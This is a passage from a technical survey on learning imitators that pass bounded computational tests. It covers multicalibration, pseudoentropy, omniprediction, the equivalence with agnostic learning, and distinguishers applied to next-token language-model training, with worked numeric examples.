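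$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*-p-\varepsilon c)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*-p)^2\bigr]-2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c\,(p^*-p)\bigr]+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c^2\bigr].$$

The middle term subtracts more than $2\varepsilon^2$, because the test's advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$. The last term adds at most $\varepsilon^2$, because $|c| \le 1$. The squared error therefore falls by at least $\varepsilon^2$ each round. Clipping cannot raise the error, because $p^*$ lies between 0 and 1. An imitator that starts at ½ is off by at most ½, so its squared error starts at no more than ¼. Since the squared error cannot fall below zero, the procedure stops after at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which is 25 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2,500 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

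In an example small enough to work by hand, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a colleague answers requests for meetings. Half of the requests come from clients and half from coworkers, and each group's requests are split evenly between morning and afternoon. One test outputs 1 if the colleague says "yes" to a client, and the other outputs 1 if the colleague says "yes" to an afternoon request. A "yes" to a client's afternoon request therefore makes both tests output 1.

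| Request | Colleague says "yes" | Imitator at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client, morning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Client, afternoon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Coworker, afternoon | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coworker, morning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average squared error | | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.120 |

In the first round, the client test outputs 1 on ¼(1 + 0.5) = 37.5% of the colleague's answers and on ¼(0.5 + 0.5) = 25% of the imitator's. The advantage is 0.125, so the procedure raises the imitator's probability by 0.1 for all clients. This makes the imitator less accurate for clients who ask for an afternoon, for whom its probability had been exactly right.

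In the second round, the afternoon test outputs 1 on ¼(0.5 + 0) = 12.5% of the colleague's answers and on ¼(0.6 + 0.5) = 27.5% of the imitator's. The advantage is 0.15, so the procedure lowers the probability by 0.1 for all afternoon requests, which also corrects the error introduced in the first round. Both tests now have an advantage of exactly 0.1, and the procedure stops.

The imitator is still far from the colleague, at a statistical distance of ¼(0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.3, which is three times the advantage of either test. One third of that distance comes from coworkers who ask for a morning, who are in neither group. A test that also received the imitator's predictions could detect the whole difference. It could output 1 on a "yes" if the predicted probability is at least 0.5, and on a "no" if it is lower. It would then output 1 on 85% of the colleague's answers and 55% of the imitator's.

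The imitator's size follows from the number of rounds, because each round adds two copies of a test, one to compute $A(x,1)$ and one to compute $A(x,0)$, and a few gates for the arithmetic. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the imitator contains at most 50 copies of tests of size $s$, and in general its size is $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$. The same bound holds if the tests receive predictions, because the circuit built so far can supply them in each round.

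All of this depends on what the tests can read. If the hospital later adds blood results to every file, a predictor that used to pass may fail a test that uses them. Dwork and colleagues point out that the procedure can then resume from the current predictor, and each failed test still brings the predictor closer to nature's true probabilities. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1, the procedure still takes at most 25 rounds in total, however many times the hospital adds information.

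#### More than two possible actions

*How to fake auxiliary input* (Jetchev and Pietrzak, 2014) extended the result from a single yes-or-no answer to actions of several bits, in what cryptographers call the leakage simulation lemma. In this setting, the action is a few bits of information about a secret that leak from a device, for example through its power consumption. If an efficient simulator can produce fake leaks that an attacker cannot tell from real ones, the attacker could have produced the fakes itself, and so learns little from the device.

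If an action is $\ell$ bits long, there are $2^\ell$ possible actions, and Jetchev and Pietrzak put the imitator's complexity at $O(2^{3\ell}/\varepsilon^2)$ times that of the tests. Their proof had a flaw, and a corrected one gives $2^{5\ell}/\varepsilon^2$. For 32 possible actions, this raises the factor that depends on the number of actions from about 33,000 to about 34 million. The corrected bound is still polynomial in the number of actions, but a 100-bit reply has $2^{100}$ possible values, so the lemma is of no direct use for whole passages of text.

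With many actions, passing tests that receive predictions and achieving full multicalibration no longer take about the same amount of computation. A prediction is now a list of probabilities, one for each action, and multicalibration has to hold separately for each distinct list. The number of lists grows exponentially with the number of actions. Hu and Vadhan prove that multicalibration requires computation exponential in the number of actions in the worst case, even with a single, extremely simple test. They also prove that an imitator needs only polynomial computation to pass every test that receives the list of probabilities.

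### Which comes first, the tests or the imitator

The theorem fixes the size of the tests first and then provides an imitator, which may be larger than any of them. Replay is an extreme example, which Trevisan and colleagues credit to Elad Verbin. Suppose a demonstrator writes 1,000-bit strings with no input, and the imitator stores a long list of these strings and repeats one at random. There are fewer than $2^{26{,}000}$ different circuits with 1,000 gates and 1,000 input bits, so by a standard bound on sampling error, a list of about 900,000 strings is enough to keep every such circuit's advantage below 0.1. But a reader who saw about 1,100 of the imitator's strings would have roughly an even chance of noticing a repeat. The imitator passes because each test receives only one string and is too small to contain the list.

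There may be no imitator that is smaller than the tests it must fool. Trevisan and colleagues prove that for every size $s$ there is a demonstrator, computable with moderately more than $s$ gates, whose answers no imitator of size $s$ can match more than about 55% of the time. A test somewhat larger than the imitator can compute the demonstrator's answer and output 1 if the answer it is given matches. It outputs 1 on all of the demonstrator's answers and at most about 55% of the imitator's, so its advantage is at least about 0.45.

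In cryptography, by contrast, a secure pseudorandom generator runs in a fixed polynomial time and passes tests of every polynomial size, including tests that run much longer than the generator. The regularity lemma does not provide such an imitator for an arbitrary demonstrator. It gives a suitable imitator for each polynomial limit on the tests, but there may be no single imitator that works for all limits. Hu and Vadhan stress that informal statements of a closely related theorem tend to hide this distinction. If an overseer's budget later grows beyond the chosen limit, the lemma no longer guarantees that the imitator will fool the overseer.

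There is a way around part of this restriction. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, prove that every demonstrator has what they call a supersimulator, an imitator that passes even tests polynomially larger than itself. The catch is that the size of the tests now depends on the demonstrator. The idea is to let the tests grow along with the imitator:

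- Allow tests up to, say, the hundredth power of the imitator's current size.
- Whenever one of them has an advantage above 0.1, add it to the imitator as before. The imitator is now much larger, and so is the limit on the tests.
- Each success still lowers the squared error by at least 0.01, so there can be at most 25 successes. After the last one, the imitator passes every test up to the hundredth power of its own size.

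This does not contradict the result about small imitators, where the demonstrator was chosen to be slightly too hard for imitators of a given size. Here the demonstrator is fixed first, and it cannot be slightly too hard at every size. But nobody can say in advance at which size the process will stop. Dwork and Tankala (2025) work out the case of the hundredth power and an advantage of 0.1 in *Supersimulators*, an earlier version of the work. For situations of $n$ bits, they can only place the size of the imitator between $n$ and $n^{10^{300}}$. For situations of 100 bits, the upper limit is a number with about $2\times10^{300}$ digits. The theorem shows that an imitator need not always be larger than its tests, but it does not give a designer with a particular limit on computation an imitator to build.

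### Learning the imitator from demonstrations

The existence proof uses the demonstrator's true probabilities to find a test that distinguishes the imitator from the demonstrator, but a learner doesn't need those probabilities. It can run a test on recorded situations with the demonstrator's actual answers, run it again on the same situations with answers drawn from the current imitator, and compare how often the test outputs 1. There must be enough demonstrations for all these comparisons to be accurate at once.

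For a class of $|\mathcal{A}|$ tests, a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for one round. Because the successful tests in earlier rounds depend on the data, the simplest safe course is to collect new demonstrations each round. Dwork and colleagues obtain a total over all rounds of order $\log(|\mathcal{A}|/(\delta\varepsilon))/\varepsilon^4$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure. These numbers don't depend on how complex the demonstrator is. In the replay example, the natural logarithm of the number of 1,000-gate circuits is about 18,000, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ one round would take on the order of 1.8 million demonstrations, and 25 rounds about 45 million.

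The number of tests can also overstate what the learner needs. Hu and colleagues replaced the logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension of the class, which is roughly the largest number of situations on which its members can produce every pattern of high and low values by a clear margin. This dimension can be finite even for an infinite class. They also proved a matching lower bound.

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of tests as a way to save data. Including every possible test would enforce the strict standard, and leaving some out demands less of the learner. In their example, a self-driving car must recognise obstacles on the road. If there is too little data to bring the overall error below 1%, the remaining errors might all fall on pedestrians and parked vehicles. A designer could choose tests that respond to large obstacles and accept more mistakes about leaves and plastic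 bags. They suggest that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 may be preferable to one where both are about 0.1. The value of such a predictor depends on whether the designer's tests cover the kinds of obstacle that matter.

By November 2026, researchers knew quite precisely how much data was needed. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) studied a requirement between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, in which the predictor must be multiaccurate and also calibrated over the whole population, but not within each group. This is enough for many of the purposes for which theorists had used multicalibration. Lu and colleagues were the first to prove that it takes less data, and they showed that the reduction depends on whether the predictor may use randomness, so that the same situation can receive different probabilities on different occasions.

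The table gives the rates for a class of $|\mathcal{G}|$ group functions, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. The last column shows each rate for a million functions and an error of 0.01, and is meant only for comparing the rows.

| Requirement | Demonstrations needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | $\log\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 240,000 |
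| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | $\log\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert/\varepsilon^2+(\log\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert)^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | $\log\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1,140,000 |

The first term is the same in every row, and multiaccuracy alone requires it. Calibration adds the rest. For multicalibration, a deterministic predictor needs no more data than a randomized one, so Lu and colleagues were surprised to find a difference for the weaker requirement.

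The greater obstacle is computation. In every round the learner has to find a test that succeeds. The obvious way is to try them all, which is feasible for a million group functions but not for $2^{26{,}000}$ circuits. Dwork and colleagues explain that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, no method can be much faster for an arbitrary class, because the search is as hard as agnostic learning, a notoriously difficult problem. Some restricted classes do allow an efficient search, and therefore an efficient way to build the imitator. Short decision trees are one such class, since a computer can list all trees with only two or three questions. The guarantee then covers only those trees, so an overseer who asks a fourth question may still be able to tell the imitator from the demonstrator.

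## What the best efficient imitator cannot learn: pseudoentropy and computational cross-entropy

An imitator can pass every efficient test and still be far from the demonstrator, and log loss gives a way to measure how far. Write $Y$ for the demonstrator's action in situation $X$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ for the entropy that the action still has once the situation is known, averaged over situations. The computational cross-entropy for a budget $s$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor within the budget can reach. Since cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence,

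$$H_s(Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+\min_{Q\text{ within }s}D\bigl((X,Y)\,\|\,(X,Q(X))\bigr),$$

where $Q(X)$ is a random action with the predictor's probabilities.

The first term is randomness in the demonstrator, which no predictor can remove. The second is structure that predictors of size $s$ are too small to use. More data does not reduce this second term, because the minimum is taken over every predictor of that size, including those that only someone with full knowledge of the demonstrator could build. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out that a limit of this kind remains whatever model and training a designer chooses.

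### Entropy as efficient observers see it

A data source has pseudoentropy of at least $k$ if there is a source with true entropy of at least $k$ that no efficient test can tell apart from it. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) credits this definition to Håstad and colleagues and illustrates it with a pseudorandom generator. The generator described earlier has a 100-bit seed and a 200-bit output, so its output has a true entropy of at most 100 bits but a pseudoentropy of 200. Pseudoentropy is never lower than true entropy, since no test can tell a source from itself.

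The conditional version of pseudoentropy is the useful one for imitation. The action $Y$ has pseudoentropy of at least $k$ given $X$ if some other response $Z$ to the same situations has $H(Z\mid X)\ge k$ and no efficient test can tell $(X,Y)$ from $(X,Z)$.

Vadhan and Zheng (2011), in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, proved that this apparent randomness is exactly what an efficient imitator fails to learn. If the number of possible actions is small, then $Y$ has pseudoentropy of at least $H(Y\mid X)+\delta$ if and only if no efficient imitator gets within a KL divergence of $\delta$. Adding the true entropy to both sides of this equivalence gives

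$$\text{pseudoentropy of }Y\text{ given }X\;\approx\;\text{computational cross-entropy of }Y\text{ given }X.$$

So the lowest loss an efficient learner can hope for roughly equals the pseudoentropy of the data. The match is approximate because each direction of the proof introduces a small error and the compute budgets for the tests and the predictors differ by a polynomial factor.

### A clerk who decrypts bytes

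Suppose a clerk receives messages encrypted with a secure public-key cipher. Each message contains one byte, and all 256 possible bytes are equally common. Anyone can encrypt a message, but only the clerk has the key to decrypt it. The clerk decrypts each message and writes down the byte. The encrypted message determines the byte, so the true entropy of the clerk's action given the message is zero.

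As with the encrypted "yes" or "no", no efficient test without the key can distinguish the clerk's answer from a random one. The pseudoentropy is therefore 8 bits, and so is the best log loss an efficient predictor can achieve. A uniform guess achieves it, since its loss is $\log_2 256=8$ bits on every message. More confident predictors do worse. For example, one that gives 90% probability to one byte and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 11.3 bits.

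The uniform guesser passes every efficient test, yet its KL divergence from the clerk is 8 bits, the maximum for a uniform guess among 256 actions. It writes the wrong byte 255 times out of 256. The table compares this clerk with one who ignores the message and writes random bytes, and with one whose messages leave five of the eight bits unencrypted.

| What the demonstrator writes | True entropy | Best efficient log loss | KL gap | Statistical distance of that imitator |
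|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random byte | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The decrypted byte | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0.996 |
| A byte with five readable bits and three encrypted | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.875 |

A developer whose model stays at a loss of 8 bits cannot tell which of the first two clerks wrote the training data, because the two records look the same without the key. More records do not help. The hybrid argument applies because anyone can produce examples of either kind by encrypting a byte and writing down the same byte or a random one.

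The decrypting clerk needs only the key and ordinary computing power. But an efficient demonstrator can have pseudoentropy noticeably higher than its true entropy only if secure pseudorandom generators exist, because Håstad and colleagues showed how to build one from any efficient process with such a gap. No assumption is needed for an inefficient demonstrator to have this gap. Once someone has filled in the huge table of coin tosses from the previous section, its true entropy is zero, but small imitators still have a cross-entropy of close to 1 bit per answer.

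### Why the two quantities agree

One direction of the theorem uses a predictor's loss as a test. Suppose some response $Z$ has 8 bits of entropy and no efficient test can distinguish it from the clerk's $Y$. No predictor can have an average loss below 8 bits on $Z$. If an efficient predictor had a much lower average loss on $Y$, its loss would distinguish $Y$ from $Z$.

A test needs a bounded score, and log loss has no upper limit, so the proof first mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the predictor. With 1% mixed in, the loss on a byte is never more than 14.7 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits. If no test has an advantage above 0.001, the mixed predictor's average losses on $Y$ and $Z$ differ by at most 0.015 bits. The original predictor's average loss on $Y$ is therefore at least 7.97 bits.

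The other direction turns a test into a predictor. Suppose that efficient tests can catch every response whose entropy exceeds the demonstrator's by at least $\delta$. Different responses may fail different tests, but the min-max theorem of game theory provides a single weighted mixture $T$ of tests that catches them all. Vadhan and Zheng build a predictor that favours the actions to which $T$ gives a high score:

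$$Q_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;2^{\,k\,T(x,y)}.$$

At $k=0$ it is uniform, and a larger $k$ follows the test more closely. Physicists know distributions of this form as Boltzmann distributions. The proof rests on an exact identity,

$$D(Y\,\|\,Q_k)=H(Q_k)-H(Y)-k\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[T(X,Y)]-\mathbb{E}[T(X,Q_k)]\bigr),$$

in which every entropy and divergence is conditional on $X$. Now choose $k$ so that the predictor's entropy exceeds the demonstrator's by exactly $\delta$. The predictor is then one of the responses that $T$ catches, so the last term subtracts something positive, and the divergence is below $\delta$.

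We can check this with the colleague who says "yes" 75% of the time. Let $T$ output 1 on "yes" and 0 on "no". With $k=1$, the predictor says "yes" with probability 2/3. Its entropy is 0.918 bits, the colleague's is 0.811, and the test's advantage is 0.083. The divergence is therefore 0.918 − 0.811 − 0.083 = 0.024 bits, down from 0.189 for the uniform predictor. At $k=\log_2 3$, the predictor says "yes" exactly 75% of the time.

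#### When there are too many possible actions

The theorem fails when the set of possible actions is very large. Vadhan and Zheng's counterexample uses a one-way permutation, which gives each $n$-bit string its own scrambled version. Scrambling is easy, but unscrambling is infeasible. The demonstrator sees a scrambled string and writes the original, which no efficient imitator can do. Anyone can check an answer by scrambling it, so observers can detect the imitator's failure. The same check exposes every response that is more random than the demonstrator's, so the pseudoentropy is close to zero.

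A second version of the theorem covers large action sets by requiring the predictor to compute only a relative weight for each action. The weights need not sum to 1. For the unscrambling demonstrator, a predictor can give weight 1 to a string that scrambles to $x$ and weight $2^{-2n}$ to every other string. These weights describe the demonstrator almost perfectly, and a computer can quickly find the weight of any single string. But an imitator would have to search through $2^n$ strings to produce the answer.

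For long texts, theorists usually apply the small-set theorem to one piece at a time. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that if data have $k$ bits of pseudoentropy, measured one bit at a time, no efficient scheme in a class that includes arithmetic coding can compress them to noticeably less than $k$ bits.

### One imitator for many losses

A predictor that does well on one measure, such as accuracy, can do badly on another, such as log loss. Suppose half of the clerk's messages arrive unencrypted. An efficient imitator can copy those bytes, but it has to guess the rest. If it assigns probability 1 to the same byte for every encrypted message, it is right 50.2% of the time, which is the best possible rate, but its log loss is infinite. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over the 256 bytes, a guess drawn from its probabilities is right just as often, and its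 log loss is 4 bits, which is also the best possible.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta and colleagues explain why such an all-purpose imitator exists. They treat multicalibration as a way of dividing the situations into pieces. Within each piece that isn't too small, efficient tests can't reliably distinguish the demonstrator's actions from independent draws from one fixed distribution. For the clerk, the encrypted messages can form one piece, and the unencrypted messages can form a piece for each byte. Once an efficient predictor has the piece, nothing else about the situation helps it. So for any loss, the best efficient prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss under that piece's distribution. Learning theorists call a predictor that works for every loss in this way an omnipredictor.

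This gives a simpler proof of Vadhan and Zheng's theorem when the number of actions is a small constant. It also covers guessing, where an efficient guesser's best success rate is $2^{-k}$ and $k$ measures a different kind of pseudoentropy, called average min-entropy. For the clerk with half the messages unencrypted, $k$ is 0.99 bits, while ordinary pseudoentropy is 4 bits. The same imitator is optimal by both measures.

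The pieces also show where the unlearned part lies. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, in a later version by Holenstein, concerns demonstrators who always give the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. If every efficient predictor is wrong at least 10% of the time, the answers look like fair coin tosses on some set of at least 20% of the situations. Casacuberta and colleagues removed the assumption that the demonstrator is hard to predict. In their version, every large enough piece contains such a set, and the set is larger when the answers in the piece are more balanced. If 70% of the answers in a piece are "yes", the answers look like coin tosses on at least 60% of the piece.

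*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) turns this into a measure of difficulty for many losses. It measures how little noise an adversary must add before the demonstrator's answers look completely random. For the demonstrator whom efficient predictors get wrong 10% of the time, the adversary can replace the answers outside the hard set with coin tosses, which flips at most 40% of all answers. For a demonstrator who is easy to predict, the adversary has to flip about half. The paper proves that for any convex loss, the lowest loss a class of predictors can reach corresponds exactly to the least noise that hides the demonstrator from that class, when noise is measured in a way that matches the loss. It also shows that a single way of adding noise is nearly optimal for many losses at once, and that this noise is the mathematical dual of an omnipredictor.

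### How much calibration is necessary

For actions of $\ell$ bits, the number of pieces in the general multicalibration theorem is of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{2^\ell-1}$. With 8-bit actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{255}$.

Hu and Vadhan found that most of this is unnecessary. Let $S$ be an imitator that satisfies multiaccuracy, so that no efficient test can tell its actions from the demonstrator's. For log loss, their central identity is

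$$\bigl[H(S)-H(Y)\bigr]-D(Y\,\|\,S)=\bigl(\text{loss of }S\text{ on its own actions}\bigr)-\bigl(\text{loss of }S\text{ on the demonstrator's actions}\bigr).$$

The first bracket measures how much more random the imitator is than the demonstrator, and the divergence measures how far the imitator is from the demonstrator. The two are equal if the imitator's log loss on the demonstrator's actions equals the loss expected under its own probabilities. This is a single extra condition for log loss, of a kind Hu and Vadhan call weight-restricted calibration. Full calibration imposes a condition for every possible weighting of the predictions.

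The condition excludes the multiaccurate hospital program from the previous section, which predicts near-certain survival for some patients and near-certain death for the others, although every patient's chance of survival is 50%. Suppose it gives the first group a 99% chance of survival and the second group 1%. Its average loss would be 0.08 bits per patient if outcomes were drawn from its own predictions, but it is 3.33 bits on real patients. A program that predicts 50% for everyone has a loss of 1 bit in both cases, so it meets the condition.

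An imitator that meets both requirements has nearly the lowest loss that any efficient predictor can have. By the extra condition, its loss on the demonstrator is at most about its own entropy. Its entropy is at most the pseudoentropy because it passes the tests, and no efficient predictor can have a loss much below the pseudoentropy. The same imitator can satisfy one such condition for each loss in a chosen family, and it is then nearly optimal for all of them. However, the imitator is larger than the predictors it competes with, by a factor that includes $1/\varepsilon^2$.

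The computation required is polynomial in the number of actions, provided the losses are easy to compute. Log loss, squared loss and the rate of wrong guesses all qualify.

Hu and Vadhan prove an exponential lower bound for full multicalibration using a setting where the situation is a string of $n$ bits and an action names one of the $n$ positions. The only test looks up the bit at the named position. For some demonstrator, every imitator that passes this test and meets one particular calibration condition, each to within 0.05, has size exponential in $n$. Multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy both include that condition, so they also require exponential size. The condition comes from an artificial loss that is itself very hard to compute, which is why the result does not contradict the polynomial bound for ordinary losses.

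### Passing weak tests without predicting anything

So far the tests have included everything within a computing budget. When the class of tests is narrower, an imitator may pass all of them and still be useless as a predictor. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, Casacuberta and colleagues give a simple example. The demonstrator sees a row of $n$ fair coin tosses and reports the last one. The tests are symmetric functions, so they can depend on the number of heads but not on the order of the tosses.

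An imitator that always reports the first toss passes all of these tests with an advantage of exactly zero, because swapping the first and last tosses does not change the number of heads. But the first toss carries no information about the last, so the imitator agrees with the demonstrator only half the time. Reinterpreting the imitator's answers does not help either, because whichever answer it gives, the demonstrator's is equally likely to be heads or tails.

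A symmetric rule can do better than this. The majority of three tosses agrees with the last toss 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 tosses agrees with it about 54% of the time. So an imitator can fool every observer in a class and still predict worse than some members of that class. This does not conflict with Vadhan and Zheng's theorem, because their tests could compare the demonstrator's answer with the first toss and so distinguish it from this imitator's answer with an advantage of 0.5.

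#### Training an imitator is as hard as agnostic learning

An agnostic learner has to find a predictor nearly as accurate as the best one in a given class, without assuming that any predictor in the class is good. Earlier work used the boosting construction to show that anyone who can do this can also train a multiaccurate imitator. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that the reverse holds too, if one can train imitators repeatedly on data with altered answers. The coin example suggested otherwise, since a multiaccurate imitator may predict nothing.

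The method averages many imitators and forces each new one to differ from the last. In each round, it divides the situations into slices according to the average of the imitators so far, then trains a new imitator that passes the tests within every slice. To concentrate on one slice, it keeps the demonstrator's real answers there and replaces the answers outside it with the output of the previous training run. Averaging keeps what the tests can detect and cancels the arbitrary errors.

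With three coin tosses and plain averages, the method works quickly. The first imitator may report the first toss, and the second imitator the second toss. Their average then gives the number of heads in the first two tosses. Within a slice where that number is known, the total number of heads determines the last toss, so symmetric tests can now check it. The third imitator must therefore report the last toss.

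In general, agnostic learning with an error of $\varepsilon$ takes $O(1/\varepsilon^5)$ runs of the imitation trainer, each accurate to within a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Training an imitator takes $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ runs of an agnostic learner. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 runs for the first task and 100 for the second. Both counts are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so neither task can be fundamentally easier than the other.

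The equivalence means that, for a general-purpose trainer, fooling a class of observers is no easier than predicting as well as they can. Known lower bounds for agnostic learning therefore apply to imitation, including those for statistical-query algorithms, which use averages over the data rather than individual examples. For many classes, how hard the problem is for these algorithms depends on the degree of the polynomials that approximate the class.

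The result covers yes-or-no answers when the distribution of situations is fixed and known. It also concerns a trainer that must succeed for every demonstrator, which the method relies on when it gives the trainer artificial answers. A particular demonstrator may be much easier to imitate than the worst one.

### Other measures for bounded observers

Several other theories describe how data look to an observer with limited computation. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, call an efficient estimate of an unknown quantity optimal if no other efficient estimate has a noticeably lower average squared error. They intend these estimates to serve as probabilities for facts that enough computation would settle, such as the value of the clerk's byte. An estimate is optimal in their sense when its errors are nearly uncorrelated with every efficiently computable function,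 which is multiaccuracy for the class of all such functions.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced predictive V-information, the amount by which seeing the situation lowers the best log loss that a chosen family V of predictors can achieve. For efficient predictors without the key, the encrypted message contains zero bits of usable information about the byte, because their best loss is 8 bits whether or not they see the message. After decryption, the message contains 8 bits of usable information. Computation can therefore create usable information, whereas processing a message can never increase its Shannon information.

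These quantities measure how well an observer can predict the data, but not how much the observer must learn to do so. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures the two separately. It considers programs that run within a time limit, and picks the one that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can extract, and the number of bits is the time-bounded entropy. Random bytes have a high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes the uniform distribution. The same is true of the decrypting clerk's bytes for anyone without the key. An imitator's loss on a writer with many learnable habits can be just as high in bits per byte, but reaching that loss requires a much longer program.

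## Imitating long sequences: next-token training and online prediction

Training scores a language model's predictions one token at a time. But an imitator can pass small tests of each prediction and still fail an easy test of the whole answer.

Consider again the demonstrator who receives a scrambled string and writes the original bit by bit. Suppose the original is 200 bits long and nobody can predict a bit faster than by trying out completions. An imitator with time to try about a million completions tosses a coin for each of the first 180 bits. For the last 20, it scrambles the string with each of the $2^{20}$ possible endings and looks for the result that matches the scrambled string it was given.

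This imitator does well if each test covers only the next bit after a prefix the demonstrator wrote. Its last 20 bits are always right, and a test limited to a thousand completions has an advantage below 0.001 on the earlier bits. But if the imitator writes the whole answer itself, it is right with probability $2^{-180}$, and anyone can detect the failure by scrambling the answer once.

Small errors also add up, because the KL divergence over a document is the sum of the divergences at each token. A gap of 0.001 nats per token becomes 1 nat over a thousand tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the statistical distance is at most about 0.71. In practice, a model also continues from its own slightly wrong text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that a model's output grows steadily more random as it gets longer, nearly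 as much in large models as in small ones.

### From a failed test to a better prediction

Cryptographers faced the same question about pseudorandom generators. Yao's theorem shows that if no efficient algorithm can predict any bit from the bits before it noticeably better than chance, then no efficient test can noticeably distinguish the whole string from random bits. *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives a version with explicit bounds. If a test distinguishes an $m$-bit output from random bits with advantage $\varepsilon$, then an algorithm not much slower than the test can predict some bit from the bits before it with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/m$. For 200 bits and an advantage of 0.1, this probability is at least 50.05%.

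The proof uses the hybrid argument again, this time within a single string. As the generator's bits replace 200 random bits one at a time from the left, at least one replacement must contribute 0.0005 or more of the test's advantage. To predict the bit at that position, a predictor takes the generator's earlier bits, guesses the next bit by tossing a coin, fills in the rest with more coin tosses, and runs the test on the resulting string. It keeps its guess if the test gives the output that is more common on the generator's strings, and switches it otherwise. The bits need not be independent of one another, unlike the ten actions in the earlier hybrid argument.

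According to lecture notes by the cryptographer Leo Reyzin, the theorem does not appear in Yao's 1982 paper, which left open whether an unpredictable generator would pass every test. Yao apparently found the proof later and never published it.

The theorem does not contradict the unscrambling example, because that example makes the comparison with an imitator instead of random bits. Coin tosses are enough to fill in the rest of a random string, but filling in the rest of the imitator's answer requires running the imitator, which takes a million tries. The resulting one-bit test therefore needs more computation than the class allows.

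For text, then, the model's own continuations have to replace the coin tosses. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, start with log-linear models, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If such a model writes "the" less often than people do, counting "the" is a test that distinguishes its text from theirs. Raising the weight on "the" lowers the log loss and also weakens the test. They point out that the slope of the KL divergence with respect to each weight is exactly the advantage of the corresponding feature, so minimizing the loss brings every feature's advantage to zero. They use this to explain why generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a separate distinguisher, had become popular for images but not for text.

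Minimizing log loss makes a model hard to distinguish from the real distribution only if the model can use the distinguishing test to adjust its probabilities. For example, suppose a model of people's ages must give equal probability to every age from 0 to some maximum $m$. The best log loss comes from $m=119$, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower maximum would give that person's age probability zero. A sixth of the model's people are then 100 or older, which is easy to notice. A model that could give those ages less probability would have a lower loss and be harder to distinguish from the real population.

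Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also gave an efficient method for models that generate text one token at a time, but it handles only tests of a single token, and the designer has to find each test and build it into the model.

### Tests that read several tokens

Cao and Vempala removed both restrictions. Their tests work on a document of $n$ tokens that the demonstrator wrote. At position $i$, a next-$k$-token test receives the beginning $s_i$, which is everything before that position, and then $k$ more tokens. These are either the document's own, $w_i$, or the model's continuation of the same beginning, $\tilde w_i$. The advantage is an average over positions:

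$$a(T)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\Pr[T(s_i,\tilde w_i)=1]-\Pr[T(s_i,w_i)=1]\bigr).$$

If this is negative, swapping the test's two outputs makes it positive. A test might output 1 if a line of arithmetic contains a mistake or a sentence breaks a rule of grammar. Many language model benchmarks are tests of this kind.

A model passes if it is close enough to the demonstrator. Cao and Vempala prove that no $k$-token test has an advantage above $\sqrt{kd/2}$, where $d$ is the KL divergence per token in nats. For ten-token tests and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a divergence of 0.002 nats per token is small enough. No efficient model achieves a divergence nearly that small for a demonstrator like the decrypting clerk. Their main theorem therefore requires a model whose loss would barely fall if the model were somewhat larger, rather than a small divergence.

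#### How a test improves the model

Suppose the test checks stretches of ten tokens for wrong sums. It finds them in 30% of the model's stretches and 20% of the demonstrator's, so its advantage is $\alpha=0.1$. Stretches that start at neighbouring positions overlap, and the model cannot adjust them all at once. Cao and Vempala therefore sort the stretches into ten groups. One group contains the stretches that start at tokens 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the next contains those that start at tokens 2, 12, 22 and so on. Stretches within a group do not overlap. The overall advantage is an average over the groups, so at least one group has an advantage of at least $\alpha$.

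In that group they give each stretch $w$ a new probability,

$$q'(w\mid s)=\frac{q(w\mid s)\,e^{-\alpha T(s,w)}}{Z(s)},$$

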